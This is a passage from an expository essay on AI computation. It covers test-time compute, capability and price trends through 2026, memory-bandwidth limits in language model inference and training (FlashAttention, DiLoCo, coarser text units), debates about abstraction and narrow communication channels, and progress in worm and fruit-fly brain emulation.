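A model can also use more computation while it answers. Producing one token takes about 2N FLOP for a model with N parameters, so writing 10,000 tokens of working takes about a hundred times as much computation as writing 100. Since 2024, developers have used reinforcement learning to train "reasoning models" to make good use of long working. Gundlach and colleagues cite an estimate that this change was worth about as much as a tenfold increase in training compute, although it made each answer considerably more expensive.

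OpenAI published some of the first measurements in September 2024, for its model o1. It tested the model on AIME, a difficult mathematics exam for American high-school students, on which the earlier GPT-4o had scored 12%.

| Attempts per problem | How o1's final answer was chosen | Score |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Only one answer | 74% |
| 64 | Most common answer | 83% |
| 1,000 | Best answer according to a trained scoring program | 93% |

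The first nine points required 64 times as much computation. The next ten required another sixteenfold increase, with some help from the scoring program. Reasoning models show a similar pattern when they work for longer. In Epoch AI's data for hard competition problems, their scores rise roughly in a straight line against the logarithm of the number of tokens, so each further gain of the same size requires multiplying the computation again, until the scores approach 100%.

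Repeated attempts work especially well when a program can check the answers. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, the chance that at least one of n attempts succeeds is

1 − (1 − p)^n.

If a model has a 1% chance of solving a problem on each attempt, a hundred attempts give it a 63% chance of at least one success. Real problems vary in difficulty, so the gains are usually smaller. In 2024, Bradley Brown and colleagues had a model try to fix real software bugs. It fixed 15.9% of them with one attempt each and 56% with 250 attempts each. If every bug had been equally hard, 20 attempts would have fixed 97%. Many of the bugs were evidently too hard for the model, and more attempts without more ability wouldn't have helped much.

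*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) collects figures that allow a rough comparison between computation used to train a model and computation used to run it. It measures capability on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which applies the method of Ho and colleagues to new results as they appear. Increasing training compute tenfold adds about 15 points to the index. Getting the same benefit from a model without that extra training would take roughly 10 to 90 times as much computation each time it is used. The estimates behind this range are a few years old, and if a model can't do a task at all, running it with more computation may not help, however much is added.

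Teams of agents use computation in the same way on a larger scale, with many copies of a model working on parts of a task or trying different approaches. The expensive projects that Genewein and colleagues list include translating a 500,000-line program into another language in under two weeks and producing hundreds of mathematical manuscripts in one batch. Both kinds of work suit repeated attempts because software tests and proof checkers catch many failures.

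### Capability and cost in late 2026

METR, a research group that tests AI systems, measures a model's capability by its time horizon, which is how long a skilled person would need for tasks that the model completes half the time. In November 2026, METR reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* that public models had time horizons of up to 27 hours on a new, harder set of tasks, most of them in software. In March 2025, the figure had been about an hour. METR estimates that time horizons now double every 3.6 months, or grow about tenfold a year.

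In November 2026, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 set a record of 174 on the Epoch Capabilities Index, according to that month's issue of *The Epoch Brief*, and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra roughly tied it. The best score had been rising by about 14 points a year since September 2024. If a tenfold increase in effective compute adds 15 points, that rise implies that effective compute grew about ninefold a year. This is close to the tenfold growth that Genewein and colleagues estimate from hardware, spending and efficiency. The agreement gives both estimates some support, but they are not independent, because both rely partly on Epoch AI's data.

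It also does not show how much of the growth came from chips and how much from methods. Epoch AI observed that models had improved over the preceding year without much growth in training compute, which is hard to explain if computation alone drives progress. Better data and post-training, together with more computation at the time of use, seem the most likely explanation.

Falling prices support the same conclusion. In *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (2026), Epoch AI estimates that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score has been falling about 13-fold a year. In January 2025, scoring 75% on a test of PhD-level science cost about 30 cents a question. Less than 18 months later, it cost 0.04 cents, 750 times less. Cheaper hardware alone would have roughly halved the cost over 18 months.

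Better methods don't explain all of the remaining factor of 400. Genewein and colleagues estimate that hardware and efficiency together cut the computing cost of a fixed task by at least fourfold a year. Prices have fallen faster than that, which they attribute partly to competition and to better ways of serving many users at once. Developers also often train cheap models on the output of expensive ones. Still, prices falling this fast are hard to reconcile with the idea that a given level of capability requires a fixed amount of computation.

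### A faster algorithm for 3-SAT

Computer scientists can sometimes prove how much a new method reduces the computation a problem needs. The logic problem 3-SAT is to decide whether any choice of values for n true-or-false variables satisfies every condition in a list. Each condition involves three of the variables, such as "x is true, or y is false, or z is true". Trying every choice takes 2^n steps. By the 2020s, the best algorithm with a proven limit for the hardest cases took about 1.31^n.

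Most researchers believed the time had to grow exponentially. Under the Exponential Time Hypothesis, there is some fixed δ greater than zero for which no algorithm can solve every case in fewer than 2^(δn) steps. In October 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic each published an algorithm that refutes the hypothesis by running in 2^o(n) time, which means the exponent grows more slowly than any fixed fraction of n. OpenAI's proof included a computer-checked version, and the computer scientist Lance Fortnow reported in *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026) that researchers found simpler proofs within days.

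A made-up running time of 2^√n, which is also subexponential, shows how much such a change can matter. (The published algorithms have different running times.)

| Running time | Variables within 10^15 steps | Extra variables from tenfold compute |
|---|---|---|
| 1.31^n | about 128 | 8 or 9 |
| 2^√n | about 2,500 | about 340 |

With the old method, the worst-case computation grew exponentially with the number of variables, so no one could have bought enough computers to handle a few hundred more. Newell and Simon rejected brute-force search in 1976 because of the same exponential growth. Here a better algorithm removes an obstacle that faster machines could not.

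For now, this result shows only what is possible in principle. The guarantee applies as n becomes very large, and a subexponential algorithm can still be slower than the old ones at every size anyone needs. In *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026), Anthropic reports that an internal Claude model found the core of the algorithm with no human input, so the discovery also depended on the large amount of computation used to train and run that model.

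## 2022 to 2026: bandwidth limits in large AI models

The scaling formulas and most estimates of a model's running cost are based on the number of arithmetic operations. But when a language model writes text for one person, the chip spends nearly all its time waiting for data.

### Why writing text is slow

A model writes one token at a time, because each token depends on the ones before it, and the chip has to fetch every parameter from memory each time. Take a dense model (one that uses all its parameters for every token) with 70 billion parameters of two bytes each. Suppose it runs on the hypothetical chip from the roofline example, which has a peak of 1,000 TFLOP/s, a bandwidth of 4 terabytes per second and, for this purpose, enough memory. For each token,

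fetching the parameters takes 140 GB ÷ 4,000 GB per second = 35 milliseconds;

the arithmetic, at 2 FLOP per parameter, takes 140 billion FLOP ÷ 1,000 TFLOP/s = 0.14 milliseconds.

The model therefore generates about 29 tokens a second and uses 0.4% of the chip's peak arithmetic speed. Doubling the chip's bandwidth would double the generation rate, while making its arithmetic ten times as fast would barely change it.

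*Challenges and Research Directions for Large Language Model Inference Hardware* (Ma and Patterson, 2026) explains that when a model reads a user's prompt, it can process all the tokens together, so the chip uses each parameter it fetches for many tokens. Arithmetic is then often the limit, as it is in training. According to *FengHuang* (2025), the Qwen3 model needs roughly 100 times as many bytes per FLOP for writing its response as for reading the prompt.

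Ma and Patterson expect the bandwidth shortage to get worse. The 64-bit arithmetic speed of Nvidia's graphics processors rose 80-fold from 2012 to 2022, but their bandwidth rose only 17-fold. The trend isn't inevitable, since bandwidth grew slightly faster than 16-bit arithmetic speed in Nvidia's 2026 chips. These processors use high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which is made of stacks of memory chips placed next to the processor. Its price per unit of bandwidth rose by about 35% between 2023 and 2025, while that of ordinary memory fell by more than half between 2022 and 2025.

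Demand has also shifted towards the slow stage. *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models* (2026) points out that the extra tokens reasoning models generate all depend on bandwidth. A company that uses more computation on each answer is therefore mostly paying to move the same parameters repeatedly.

### Serving many users at once

The usual remedy is to generate text for many users at once, so that the chip uses each parameter it fetches for all of them. With 250 users, fetching the parameters still takes 35 milliseconds, and the arithmetic now takes 35 milliseconds too. Total output rises from 29 tokens a second to about 7,100, and no user waits longer than before. The two times are equal at 250 users because the chip can do 250 operations in the time it takes to fetch one byte, a ratio that *XQuant* (2025) calls the ridge point.

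This calculation leaves out what the model stores about each conversation. For every earlier token, each layer of the network keeps two sets of numbers, called keys and values, and the chip has to read all of them to write the next token. Meta's Llama models with 70 billion parameters have 80 layers, and each layer stores 8 keys and 8 values per token, with 128 numbers in each. At two bytes a number, that is

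2 × 80 × 8 × 128 × 2 bytes = about 0.33 megabytes per token.

A conversation of 10,000 tokens takes up 3.3 GB. Because each user has a different conversation, the chip can't share this reading among them.

| Users | Total tokens per second, ignoring stored context | With 10,000 tokens of context each |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 29 | 28 |
| 50 | 1,430 | 660 |
| 250 | 7,100 | 1,040 |
| 1,000 | 7,100 | 1,170 |

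The chip can't generate more than about 1,220 tokens a second in total, however many users it serves, because each token requires reading 3.3 GB of context. With 250 users, the contexts and parameters together take up 960 GB, several times what one current chip holds.

Designers had already cut this traffic a good deal. The Llama models have 64 attention heads, units that each track different relations between tokens, and each group of eight shares one set of keys and values. Without this sharing, each conversation would take up 26 GB. *Not All Attention Is Equal* (2026) describes the sharing as a way to reduce the data moved through memory. The result is a coarser model in the sense used here, because eight heads that might have stored different things now share one summary.

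Mixture-of-experts models make it harder to share fetched weights among users, because they divide much of the network into "experts" and use only a few for each token. DeepSeek-V3 has 256 experts in most layers and uses eight of them per token, or one in 32. If the experts are chosen at random for 100 users' tokens, the chip has to fetch 96% of them and uses each for only about three tokens. Using each expert for 250 tokens would take 8,000 users. The design saves a lot of arithmetic, but Ma and Patterson list it among the trends that make memory and communication harder.

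Parameters can also be reused for a single user. In 2022, Yaniv Leviathan and colleagues at Google had a small model draft several tokens, which the large model checked in one pass, as if it were reading a prompt. Their rule for accepting or rejecting each draft token gives every possible text the same probability as if the large model had written alone. The team reported speed-ups of two to three times on an 11-billion-parameter model.

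### FlashAttention

Attention, the step in which a transformer looks back at earlier tokens, causes a different kind of traffic during training and when a model reads a prompt. Each token has a query, a key and a value, which are lists of d numbers. The model multiplies a token's query by the key of every token it can look at, which gives a score for each. A function called softmax turns the scores into positive weights that add up to 1, and the output is the average of the values with those weights. For N tokens, with the queries, keys and values in matrices Q, K and V, this is

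S = QKᵀ, P = softmax(S), output = PV.

S and P are a problem because they are so large. In a medium-sized GPT-2 model with N = 1,024 and d = 64, each head's Q has about 65,000 numbers, but S has over a million. The standard program writes S to main memory, reads it back to calculate P, then writes P and reads it back too. *FlashAttention* (Dao, Fu and colleagues, 2022) computes the same result without these four transfers.

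The obstacle was softmax, which finds each weight by raising e to the power of the score and dividing by the total for the whole row. This seems to require every score in the row before any weight can be finished, but the program can keep running totals and divide at the end. Suppose the exponentials for four tokens are 1, 3, 4 and 2, and their values are 10, 20, 30 and 40. The first two tokens give a total weight of 4 and a weighted sum of 70. The next two give 6 and 200. Adding the totals and dividing gives 270/10 = 27, exactly the same result as processing all four tokens at once.

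In practice, exponentials of large scores can exceed what the chip can represent, so the program first subtracts the largest score it has seen in the row. When a larger one turns up, it shrinks the running totals by the appropriate factor. The whole method goes as follows:

1. Cut K and V into blocks that fit in the small, fast memory on the chip, and cut Q into blocks as well.
2. Load one block of K and the matching block of V.
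3. Load a block of Q, along with the output so far and, for each row, the largest score and total weight so far.
4. Calculate the scores for this pair of blocks, update the output and the running figures, and write those back. The scores themselves never leave the chip.
5. Repeat for the other blocks of Q, then move on to the next block of K and V.

If the fast memory holds M numbers, a block of K and V has on the order of M/d rows, so there are about Nd/M blocks. For each one, the program goes through Q and the output once, which moves about Nd numbers. The total traffic is therefore proportional to

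Nd × Nd/M = N²d²/M,

compared with N² for the standard method when N is much larger than d. With d = 64 and room for 50,000 numbers, that is a twelfth as much, apart from constant factors.

Training needs the attention weights again for the backward pass, which works back from the errors. FlashAttention recalculates them from Q and K, which is faster than storing them and reading them back. Dao and colleagues measured the forward and backward passes together for GPT-2 on an Nvidia A100.

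| | Standard attention | FlashAttention |
|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic (billion FLOP) | 66.6 | 75.2 |
| Main-memory traffic (GB) | 40.3 | 4.4 |
| Time (milliseconds) | 41.7 | 7.3 |

FlashAttention does 13% more arithmetic than standard attention but runs almost six times as fast, so choosing between them by counting FLOP would favor the slower method. Many earlier researchers had roughly followed that measure, developing approximate kinds of attention that needed less arithmetic but often ran no faster. The gain was smaller for complete training runs because attention is only part of the work. With FlashAttention, GPT-2 trained up to three times as fast as with a common software library, and BERT-large trained 15% faster than the existing speed record.

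FlashAttention also made longer inputs practical. In the Path-X puzzle, a model reads a picture as a sequence of 16,000 pixels and decides whether a path connects two points. Earlier transformers had done no better than guessing, but one with FlashAttention got 61.4% right. The score is modest, but it came from moving less data, without a new theory of how to solve such puzzles.

Dao and colleagues proved only that no exact method could do better at every size of fast memory, which left open whether one could do better at some sizes. Saha and Ye (2024) proved in *The I/O Complexity of Attention, or How Optimal is Flash Attention?* that when M is at least d², no exact method can reduce memory traffic below N²d²/M by more than a constant factor, even if it uses faster ways of multiplying matrices. Doubling the fast memory therefore halves the minimum traffic for attention, but reduces it by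 only about 30% for an ordinary matrix product.

FlashAttention does little to reduce the delay that stored context causes when a model generates text. Each new token has only one query, and the chip still has to read every stored key and value once to compute attention for it.

### The bottleneck moves onto the chip

Each new generation of chips has needed a new version of FlashAttention. FlashAttention-2 reached only 35% of peak speed on Nvidia's H100. *FlashAttention-3* (Shah, Bikshandi and colleagues, 2024) reached up to 75% by having the chip move data and calculate softmax while it multiplied other blocks. *FlashAttention-4* (Zadouri, Hoehnerbach and colleagues, 2026) reached 1,613 TFLOP/s, or 71% of peak, on the later B200.

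By then, main memory was no longer the biggest problem. The B200 multiplies matrices more than twice as fast as the H100, but on each of its processing units the circuits for exponentials and the links to fast memory are no faster. For one typical pair of blocks, Zadouri and colleagues calculate that the multiplications take 2,048 clock cycles, the exponentials another 2,048, and reading from the fast memory 1,536. A program that did these one after another would leave the multiplying circuits idle most of the time. Their program therefore overlaps these steps and calculates some of the exponentials with ordinary multiplications and additions. It also skips adjusting the running totals when the largest score has barely changed.

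In the backward pass, traffic within the chip was still the limit. Reading from fast memory took about 30% more cycles than the multiplications, so Zadouri and colleagues had pairs of processing units share some of the data. *Efficient FlashAttention on Blackwell via Fixed-Shift Softmax and Persistent Scheduling* (2026) goes further by storing some partial results in 16 bits instead of 32. By its estimate, this reduces the time for on-chip traffic from 2,688 cycles to 2,432, just below the 2,560 that the multiplications need.

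*Hardware-Aware FP4 FlashAttention-4* (2026) reports that attention using 4-bit numbers runs at up to 2.13 times the speed of the 16-bit version in favourable cases. The chip's multiplication speeds up by much more than that, but the softmax between the two matrix products doesn't speed up with it, which limits the overall gain.

Code written in Triton, a language that leaves much of the data movement to its compiler, was up to 2.7 times slower than FlashAttention-4 on the same chip. Zadouri and colleagues wrote FlashAttention-4 in a language embedded in Python that keeps low-level control. Its forward pass compiles in 2.5 seconds instead of 55, and they say that engineers with a few months' experience can extend it. Although the language saved them development time, the program runs fast because of their own decisions about where to keep data.

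### Training across slow links

Large training runs have the same problem between chips. In ordinary data-parallel training, each group of chips has a copy of the model and works on its own share of the text. After every step, the groups average their gradients, which determine how each parameter should change. For the 70-billion-parameter model, each copy has to exchange about 140 GB at every step, which is too much to move quickly between distant buildings over an ordinary connection.

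Douillard, Feng and colleagues (2023), in *DiLoCo*, let the groups work alone for hundreds of steps. Each one starts from the same parameters θ, trains on its own text for H steps, and ends up with its own version θₘ. The groups then average their total changes,

Δ = average of (θ − θₘ),

and apply the result to the shared model, with momentum that carries some of the previous changes forward. Everybody copies the new model and starts again. If a parameter was 1.00 and two groups moved it to 0.90 and 0.94, the average change is a fall of 0.08. It doesn't matter which of the 500 steps caused it.

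The main test of DiLoCo had eight groups training a model of 150 million parameters, with H = 500. The measure of quality was perplexity, the exponential of the loss, so lower is better. DiLoCo reached 15.02 while communicating 500 times less often than ordinary training, which reached 15.30 with the same amount of text and computation. Ordinary training for eight times as many steps reached 14.72 but took eight times as long. A later replication, *OpenDiLoCo* (2024), found ordinary training slightly ahead, at 13.68 against 13.73.

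Waiting longer does cost something. When Douillard and colleagues synchronised every 1,000 steps instead of every 50, perplexity rose by 2.9%.

In *Communication-Efficient Language Model Training Scales Reliably and Robustly* (2025), Charles, Teston and colleagues tested whether synchronising less often worsens the final loss more as models get larger. They synchronised every 30 steps and compared the loss with that of ordinary training.

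| Parameters | 2 copies | 4 copies | 8 copies |
|---|---|---|---|
| 35 million | +0.7% | +2.0% | +3.9% |
| 550 million | +0.2% | +0.7% | +1.7% |
| 2.4 billion | −0.1% | +0.3% | +1.1% |
| 10 billion | −0.2% | +0.3% | not tested |

The penalty in loss shrinks as models grow, at least up to 2.4 billion parameters. Loss falls slowly with computation, so a 1.1% difference in loss corresponds to a much larger difference in computation. By the scaling law that Charles and colleagues fitted to ordinary training, the version with eight copies does about as well as ordinary training with a fifth less computation. With four copies at 10 billion parameters, the penalty is equivalent to wasting about 6% of the computation.

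DiLoCo with a single copy, which saves no communication, also beat ordinary training by 0.2% at 10 billion parameters. The improvement therefore comes from the occasional momentum step, and splitting the work between two copies did not change it.

In return, the links can be far slower. Charles and colleagues simulated the training of a model with 405 billion parameters. Ordinary training needed 126.5 gigabits a second to keep the chips working at least half the time, while DiLoCo needed 2 if it synchronised every 100 steps. They didn't train a model of that size, so they could only extrapolate its quality.

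*Streaming DiLoCo with overlapping communication* (2025) reduced peaks in traffic by synchronising one part of the model at a time while training continued, with changes rounded to four bits. But training suffers if an update arrives more than about five steps late, and sending one over a connection of 100 megabits a second takes far longer than five steps. *Factored Gossip DiLoCo* (2026) found that at that speed, chips were busy 36% of the time with or without the overlap.

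By 2026, Google was using the idea mainly to limit the effect of chip failures. In ordinary training, one failed chip can stop all the others. In *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (2026), a central program collects changes from whichever groups of chips are ready, so working groups don't have to wait for a failed one. In a simulation of 2.4 million chips that each fail about once a year, a single synchronised system spent 40% of its time on useful work, even when it could continue with fewer chips after a failure. With the chips split into sixteen independent groups, the figure was 86%. The Google team reports that models trained this way, in real runs on the order of a thousand chips, do about as well on tests as ordinary ones.

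DiLoCo belongs with the coarser models because it replaces hundreds of separate gradients with a single net change, which gives a different model. It resembles a larger operation in that the groups do more arithmetic for every byte they exchange, but larger operations leave the answer unchanged.

### Coarser units of text

A model that has to fetch all its parameters at every step can also reduce memory traffic by covering more text per step. Several groups have tried this by replacing tokens with larger units.

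The Byte Latent Transformer, which Artidoro Pagnoni and colleagues at Meta published in December 2024, works from the raw bytes of text and groups them into patches. A small model estimates how hard each byte is to predict, and the hard ones start new patches. The "t" after "Mozar" is nearly certain, so it stays in the same patch, while the first letter of the next word usually starts a new one. The large transformer runs once per patch, and small networks convert between patches and bytes.

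At 8 billion parameters, a version of Pagnoni and colleagues' model with patches of about 4.5 bytes, roughly the length of a token, averaged 61.1 on seven tests. A Llama 3 model trained on the same data averaged 60.0. Another version, which split the text at spaces into patches of about 6 bytes, averaged 58.0. Pagnoni and colleagues concluded that longer patches can cut the arithmetic needed to run the model by up to half, with small losses on tests. Doubling the patch length also roughly halves how often the large network's parameters have to be moved for each page of text.

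Meta's Large Concept Model, from the same month, processes text one sentence at a time. An existing encoder turns each sentence into a list of 1,024 numbers, called a "concept". The model predicts the next concept, and a decoder turns it into words. For a twenty-token sentence, the main network runs once instead of twenty times.

But predicting a whole sentence at once is hard. After "They offered her the job", the next sentence might say that she accepted or that she refused. A model trained to get as close as possible to both will predict something in between, which the decoder may turn into a sentence nobody would write. The researchers got better results from diffusion, which starts with random numbers and refines them into one of the possible answers. They scaled this design up to 7 billion parameters. The resulting model summarised reasonably well, including in languages it had not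 been trained on, but its text was less fluent than that of ordinary models.

In October 2025, Chenze Shao and colleagues published CALM (Continuous Autoregressive Language Models), which uses two networks. The first compresses each group of four tokens into a single vector, from which it can recover the original tokens more than 99.9% of the time. The second writes by predicting one vector after another. Because the second network can't give probabilities for individual tokens, the researchers devised a score called BrierLM, which they calculate from samples of the model's text.

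| Model | Parameters | BrierLM (higher is better) | Training arithmetic | Arithmetic to write a token |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary transformer | 281 million | 6.05 | 100% | 100% |
| CALM, four tokens per vector | 371 million | 5.72 | 56% | 66% |

CALM loses a little quality and saves between a third and a half of the arithmetic. It may save more traffic than that. If the chip fetches 371 million parameters once for every four tokens, it fetches 93 million per token, a third of what the ordinary model needs. (The true saving is smaller, because some parts of CALM run more than once per vector.)

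Designers can also use the saved computation to enlarge the main network. Dynamic Large Concept Models, a design that appeared at the end of 2025, does this. It learns where to divide the text into units, which average about four tokens each. Its reported scores were about 2.7% better on average over twelve tests for the same amount of computation. This is the best result here for coarser units, but the gain was small and so were the models. CALM's largest model had 1.8 billion parameters. The leading commercial models are far bigger, and a method that helps at one size can stop helping at another, as the comparison of LSTMs with transformers showed.

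### Sorting the remedies

| Remedy | Sense of "higher level" | Same result as before? |
|---|---|---|
| Writing for many users at once | Larger operations | Yes, apart from rounding |
| Checking several draft tokens together | Larger operations | Same probabilities |
| FlashAttention | Larger operations | Yes, apart from rounding |
| Attention heads that share keys and values | Coarser model | No |
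| DiLoCo | Coarser model | No |
| Byte patches, concepts, CALM vectors | Coarser model | No |
| Triton and similar languages | Higher-level programming | Yes, apart from rounding |
| Recomputing instead of storing | None | Yes, apart from rounding |
| Sending data in the background | None | Depends on the delay |
| Lower precision | None | Nearly |
| Faster, larger or closer memory | None | Yes |

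Lower precision is the simplest remedy that leaves the text units unchanged. With 4-bit parameters, the 70-billion-parameter model takes up 35 GB instead of 140 and generates a token in under 9 milliseconds instead of 35. For a single user, that is a bigger gain than any of the coarser text units has given so far. XQuant combines low precision with recomputation. It stores a compressed copy of each layer's input and recomputes the keys and values when they are needed, so the chip does extra arithmetic on circuits that would otherwise be idle.

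Ma and Patterson propose changing the hardware instead. They would stack flash memory, the kind used in phones, the way makers now stack HBM. Each stack would hold 512 GB instead of 48 and read at about the same speed. Flash wears out when written to often, so it could hold a model's parameters but not the changing context of a conversation. They also propose putting processors next to the memory or directly on top of it. Cerebras and Groq had tried to avoid the bandwidth limit by filling whole chips with fast memory, but models outgrew the chips and both companies had to add external memory.

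The exact remedies help the conjecture about minds less than they seem to, because they have saved the most where many numbers interact at once, as in attention over a long prompt, or where many people request text at the same time. A single mind meets neither condition, so it would have to rely on better memory, fewer digits or a coarser model. Coarser models have so far given moderate savings with some loss of quality.

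### Does a narrow channel produce abstraction?

All of these engineers treat narrow bandwidth as a nuisance. Lawrence (2017), in *Living Together*, saw it as something that shaped human intelligence. He defined the embodiment factor of a thinking system as

embodiment factor = computing power ÷ communication bandwidth.

He took the brain's computing power to be about 10^18 FLOP/s, based on an estimate of what it would take to simulate one, and the rate at which people talk or read to be about 100 bits a second. The ratio of computing power to communication rate is then about 10^16 for a person. It is 10 for a desktop computer that does 10^10 FLOP/s and sends 10^9 bits a second.

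This gap is the basis of his argument that people need detailed models of the world and of each other. In his example, someone comes home to a silent, grieving partner and, without a word, puts the kettle on for her favourite drink. She hears it boil and understands that he knows her mother has died. The signal carries hardly any information and works only because each has a detailed model of the other. Genewein and colleagues add that machines with wide channels might not form such models, an idea they take from Lawrence's later work.

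The figure of 10^16 is uncertain. With Carlsmith's estimate of 10^15 FLOP/s it falls to 10^13, and Lawrence leaves out vision, which brings in far more than 100 bits a second. The comparison with machines depends even more on what counts as the channel. Machines can exchange data very fast, but a machine that communicates in text has a narrow channel too. A language model with 70 billion parameters does 140 billion FLOP for each token it writes. With a vocabulary of about 128,000 tokens, each token carries at most 17 bits. The model's embodiment factor is then at least 8 billion, which is much closer on a logarithmic scale to Lawrence's human than to his desktop computer.

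The experiments with coarser text give Lawrence's argument little support. If narrow channels led to better abstractions, squeezing a sentence into one vector might be expected to improve a model's understanding of it. Instead, the Large Concept Model became less fluent, and the byte-patch models did slightly worse with longer patches. CALM kept its quality fairly well, but it groups tokens in fours regardless of meaning, so a group might end halfway through a word. Its vector also keeps almost every detail, so it compresses the text without abstracting from it. The better scores of Dynamic Large Concept Models might be an exception, but that model also had a larger network.

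DiLoCo is closer to Lawrence's picture because it has several learners that can seldom communicate. But they send each other their parameters, which people can't do, and then all restart from the same model, so they never have to infer another learner's internal state. All of the models here also learned from human text, which already contains people's abstractions. A proper test would train systems without human text, require them to cooperate over channels of different bandwidths, and compare the concepts they form.

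That last point is the basis of what Genewein and colleagues call the abstraction barrier. The hypothesis, which comes from one of them, Alexander Lerchner, doesn't depend on bandwidth. It is that a system trained mainly on human writing may be confined to human concepts, because it has only handled symbols and never had to form them from experience. Genewein and colleagues imagine a modern model trained on an equally vast body of text that contains only the science known before Newton. They think it very unlikely that this model could reason its way to general relativity without calculus or the idea of universal gravitation.

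This guess is plausible, but nobody reports having run the experiment. A single human scholar limited to the same books would probably fail too, because people needed centuries and many measurements to succeed. The model that found the new algorithm for 3-SAT went beyond what people had written, but it may have done so by combining existing concepts, which the hypothesis allows. Genewein and colleagues leave open whether the barrier is real, and suggest that large groups of AI systems might surpass human level even if it is.

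They propose that machines could get through the barrier by forming new concepts from raw sensor data and testing them against the physical world. This requires a very wide channel, whereas Lawrence credits a narrow one. The two views are compatible if the input channel is wide and the output channel is narrow. Moravec counts about 10 million signals a second for the eye, around 100,000 times Lawrence's figure for speech. Children form many concepts from this visual input before they learn to talk.

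## 2024 to 2026: what brain emulation and models of human thought can do

Brain emulation researchers have less freedom than language model developers to choose designs that suit their chips, because the brain's wiring largely decides which data have to move and when. Zanichelli and colleagues reviewed brain emulation in September 2025 and estimated that fewer than 500 people worldwide were directly pursuing it.

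### Recording, mapping and simulating

An emulation needs measurements of how living neurons behave, a map of their connections, and a program that combines the two.

Researchers mostly record neural activity with calcium imaging. They alter an animal's genes so that its neurons glow when active, then film them through a microscope. Nobody has yet recorded more than 90% of any animal's neurons at once while telling them apart. The best recordings cover about half of the neurons in the roundworm *C. elegans* and about 80% of the brain of a larval zebrafish. In mice, researchers have recorded a million neurons at once, around 1% of the brain, but they measured each neuron only about once a second, far too slowly to catch single pulses.

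Researchers make the map, or connectome, from a dead brain. They cut the brain into slices tens of nanometres thick, photograph them with an electron microscope, and use software to trace each neuron from slice to slice. People then correct the software's mistakes, which took 33 person-years for the first complete map of an adult fruit fly's brain. The cost per neuron has fallen from about $16,500 for the worm to about $100 for recent work on zebrafish. At $100 each, mapping the mouse's 70 million neurons would cost $7 billion, and mammal neurons are harder to trace. The largest detailed map of mouse brain so far covers one cubic millimetre, or 0.2% of the brain.

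A connectome shows which neurons connect and through how many synapses. It shows little about how strongly each synapse acts or which signalling chemicals the cells use. Recordings of neural activity could provide some of this information, but researchers very rarely have both a recording and a connectome from the same animal.

### The worm

The worm is the easiest case because it has only about 300 neurons, and researchers have made some progress since Carlsmith wrote in 2020. A 2024 model called BAAIWorm links a simulated nervous system to a simulated body and surroundings, and the simulated worm crawls in a realistic zigzag. But models still reproduce only a few of the worm's behaviours.

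One reason is that the wiring map leaves out some of the communication between neurons. In 2023, Francesco Randi and colleagues used light to stimulate neurons in the worm's head and watched how the others responded, covering 23,433 pairs. Signals often spread differently from predictions based on the map, because neurons also release chemicals that drift to cells they have no synapses with. The worm has over 300 such signalling molecules.

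Another group trained artificial networks on recordings from 284 worms, without using the wiring. The networks could predict a worm's neural activity for up to about 20 seconds. Zanichelli and colleagues cite an estimate that highly predictive models would need almost ten times as many recordings as exist.

### A fly brain built from its wiring

The fruit fly has about 140,000 neurons in its brain. Shiu, Sterne and colleagues (2024), in *A Drosophila computational brain model reveals sensorimotor processing*, turned the fly's connectome into a working model with very few additions. Each model neuron has a voltage v, which rests at −52 millivolts, and an input g. With time in milliseconds,

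change in v per millisecond = (g − (v + 52)) / 20

change in g per millisecond = −g / 5

When v reaches −45 millivolts, the neuron fires and v returns to −52. In every neuron it connects to, g then rises by 0.275 millivolts per synapse, or falls by that much if the firing neuron is inhibitory. Under these equations, a resting neuron fires only if about 160 excitatory synapses deliver a signal at the same moment. Two excitatory neurons with 100 synapses each onto it can therefore set it off by firing together, but one of them can't do so with a single pulse.

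The 0.275 was the only number Shiu and colleagues adjusted to fit the fly. Everything else came from the connectome, earlier measurements, or software that predicts from microscope images which chemical a neuron releases. The researchers treated all neurons as identical, ignored their shapes, and assumed that each one stays silent until stimulated. The model does not include hunger, hormones or learning.

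It still predicted feeding responses well. When the researchers activated the model's sugar-sensing neurons, the signal reached the motor neuron that lifts the fly's proboscis (its feeding tube). This happened in every run with the real connection strengths, but in only one of 100 runs after they shuffled them. Earlier work had suggested that a little-understood group of taste neurons attracts flies to weakly salty food. The model predicted that these neurons would instead suppress feeding, except when the sugar was strong, and experiments on real flies confirmed both predictions.

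Experiments confirmed 91% of the 164 predictions that the researchers could test. That figure somewhat overstates the model's success, because 106 of the predictions were about whether activating a single type of neuron would move the proboscis, and most types didn't. The model got 101 of these right, but only 14 types moved the proboscis, so always predicting "no" would have got 92 right. The model was right on 84% of the other predictions.

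The model failed to predict that one type of neuron makes a fly extend its proboscis. The researchers suspect that this type works by inhibiting a second neuron that normally holds the response back. In the model the second neuron is already silent, so inhibiting it does nothing. The model also failed on a type that seems to work through neuropeptides, a class of signalling chemicals that it leaves out.

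### Giving the fly a body

In March 2026, the San Francisco company Eon Systems released a video of a virtual fly that walks towards food, stops to clean its antennae, and eats. According to Carboncopies, a foundation that promotes brain emulation, Eon's chief executive seemed to confirm online that the company had uploaded a fruit fly. In response, Carboncopies asked for careful definitions and agreed tests of success.

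Eon Systems' *How the Eon Team Produced a Virtual Embodied Fly* (2026) describes how engineers, including Shiu, connected his brain model to an existing model of the fly's visual system and a virtual body with 87 joints, also already available. Every 15 milliseconds, the program sends sensory input to the brain model and commands to the virtual body. The commands come from a handful of the more than 1,000 neurons that run from a fly's brain to its body, and the engineers set by hand how strongly each one affects speed or turning. Separate controllers, which they trained to imitate real flies, move the legs. The visual input has little effect on what the virtual fly does.

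Much of the lifelike movement therefore comes from the controllers. Bing Wen Brunton's team at the University of Washington showed how misleading such movement can be, as reported in The Transmitter's *‘Digital sphinx’ raises questions about connectome models*. They connected a model of the worm's nervous system to a fly's body and trained an artificial network to translate between them. The combined model walked, although a worm has no legs and its wiring can't contain instructions for using them. A good control, suggested by the neuroscientist Benjamin Cowley, is to test whether a randomly connected brain does just as well. Shiu's original brain model passed a similar test, in which he shuffled its connections. Eon hasn't published such a test for the complete fly, and Shiu told The Transmitter that it is fair to say the fly isn't a full copy.

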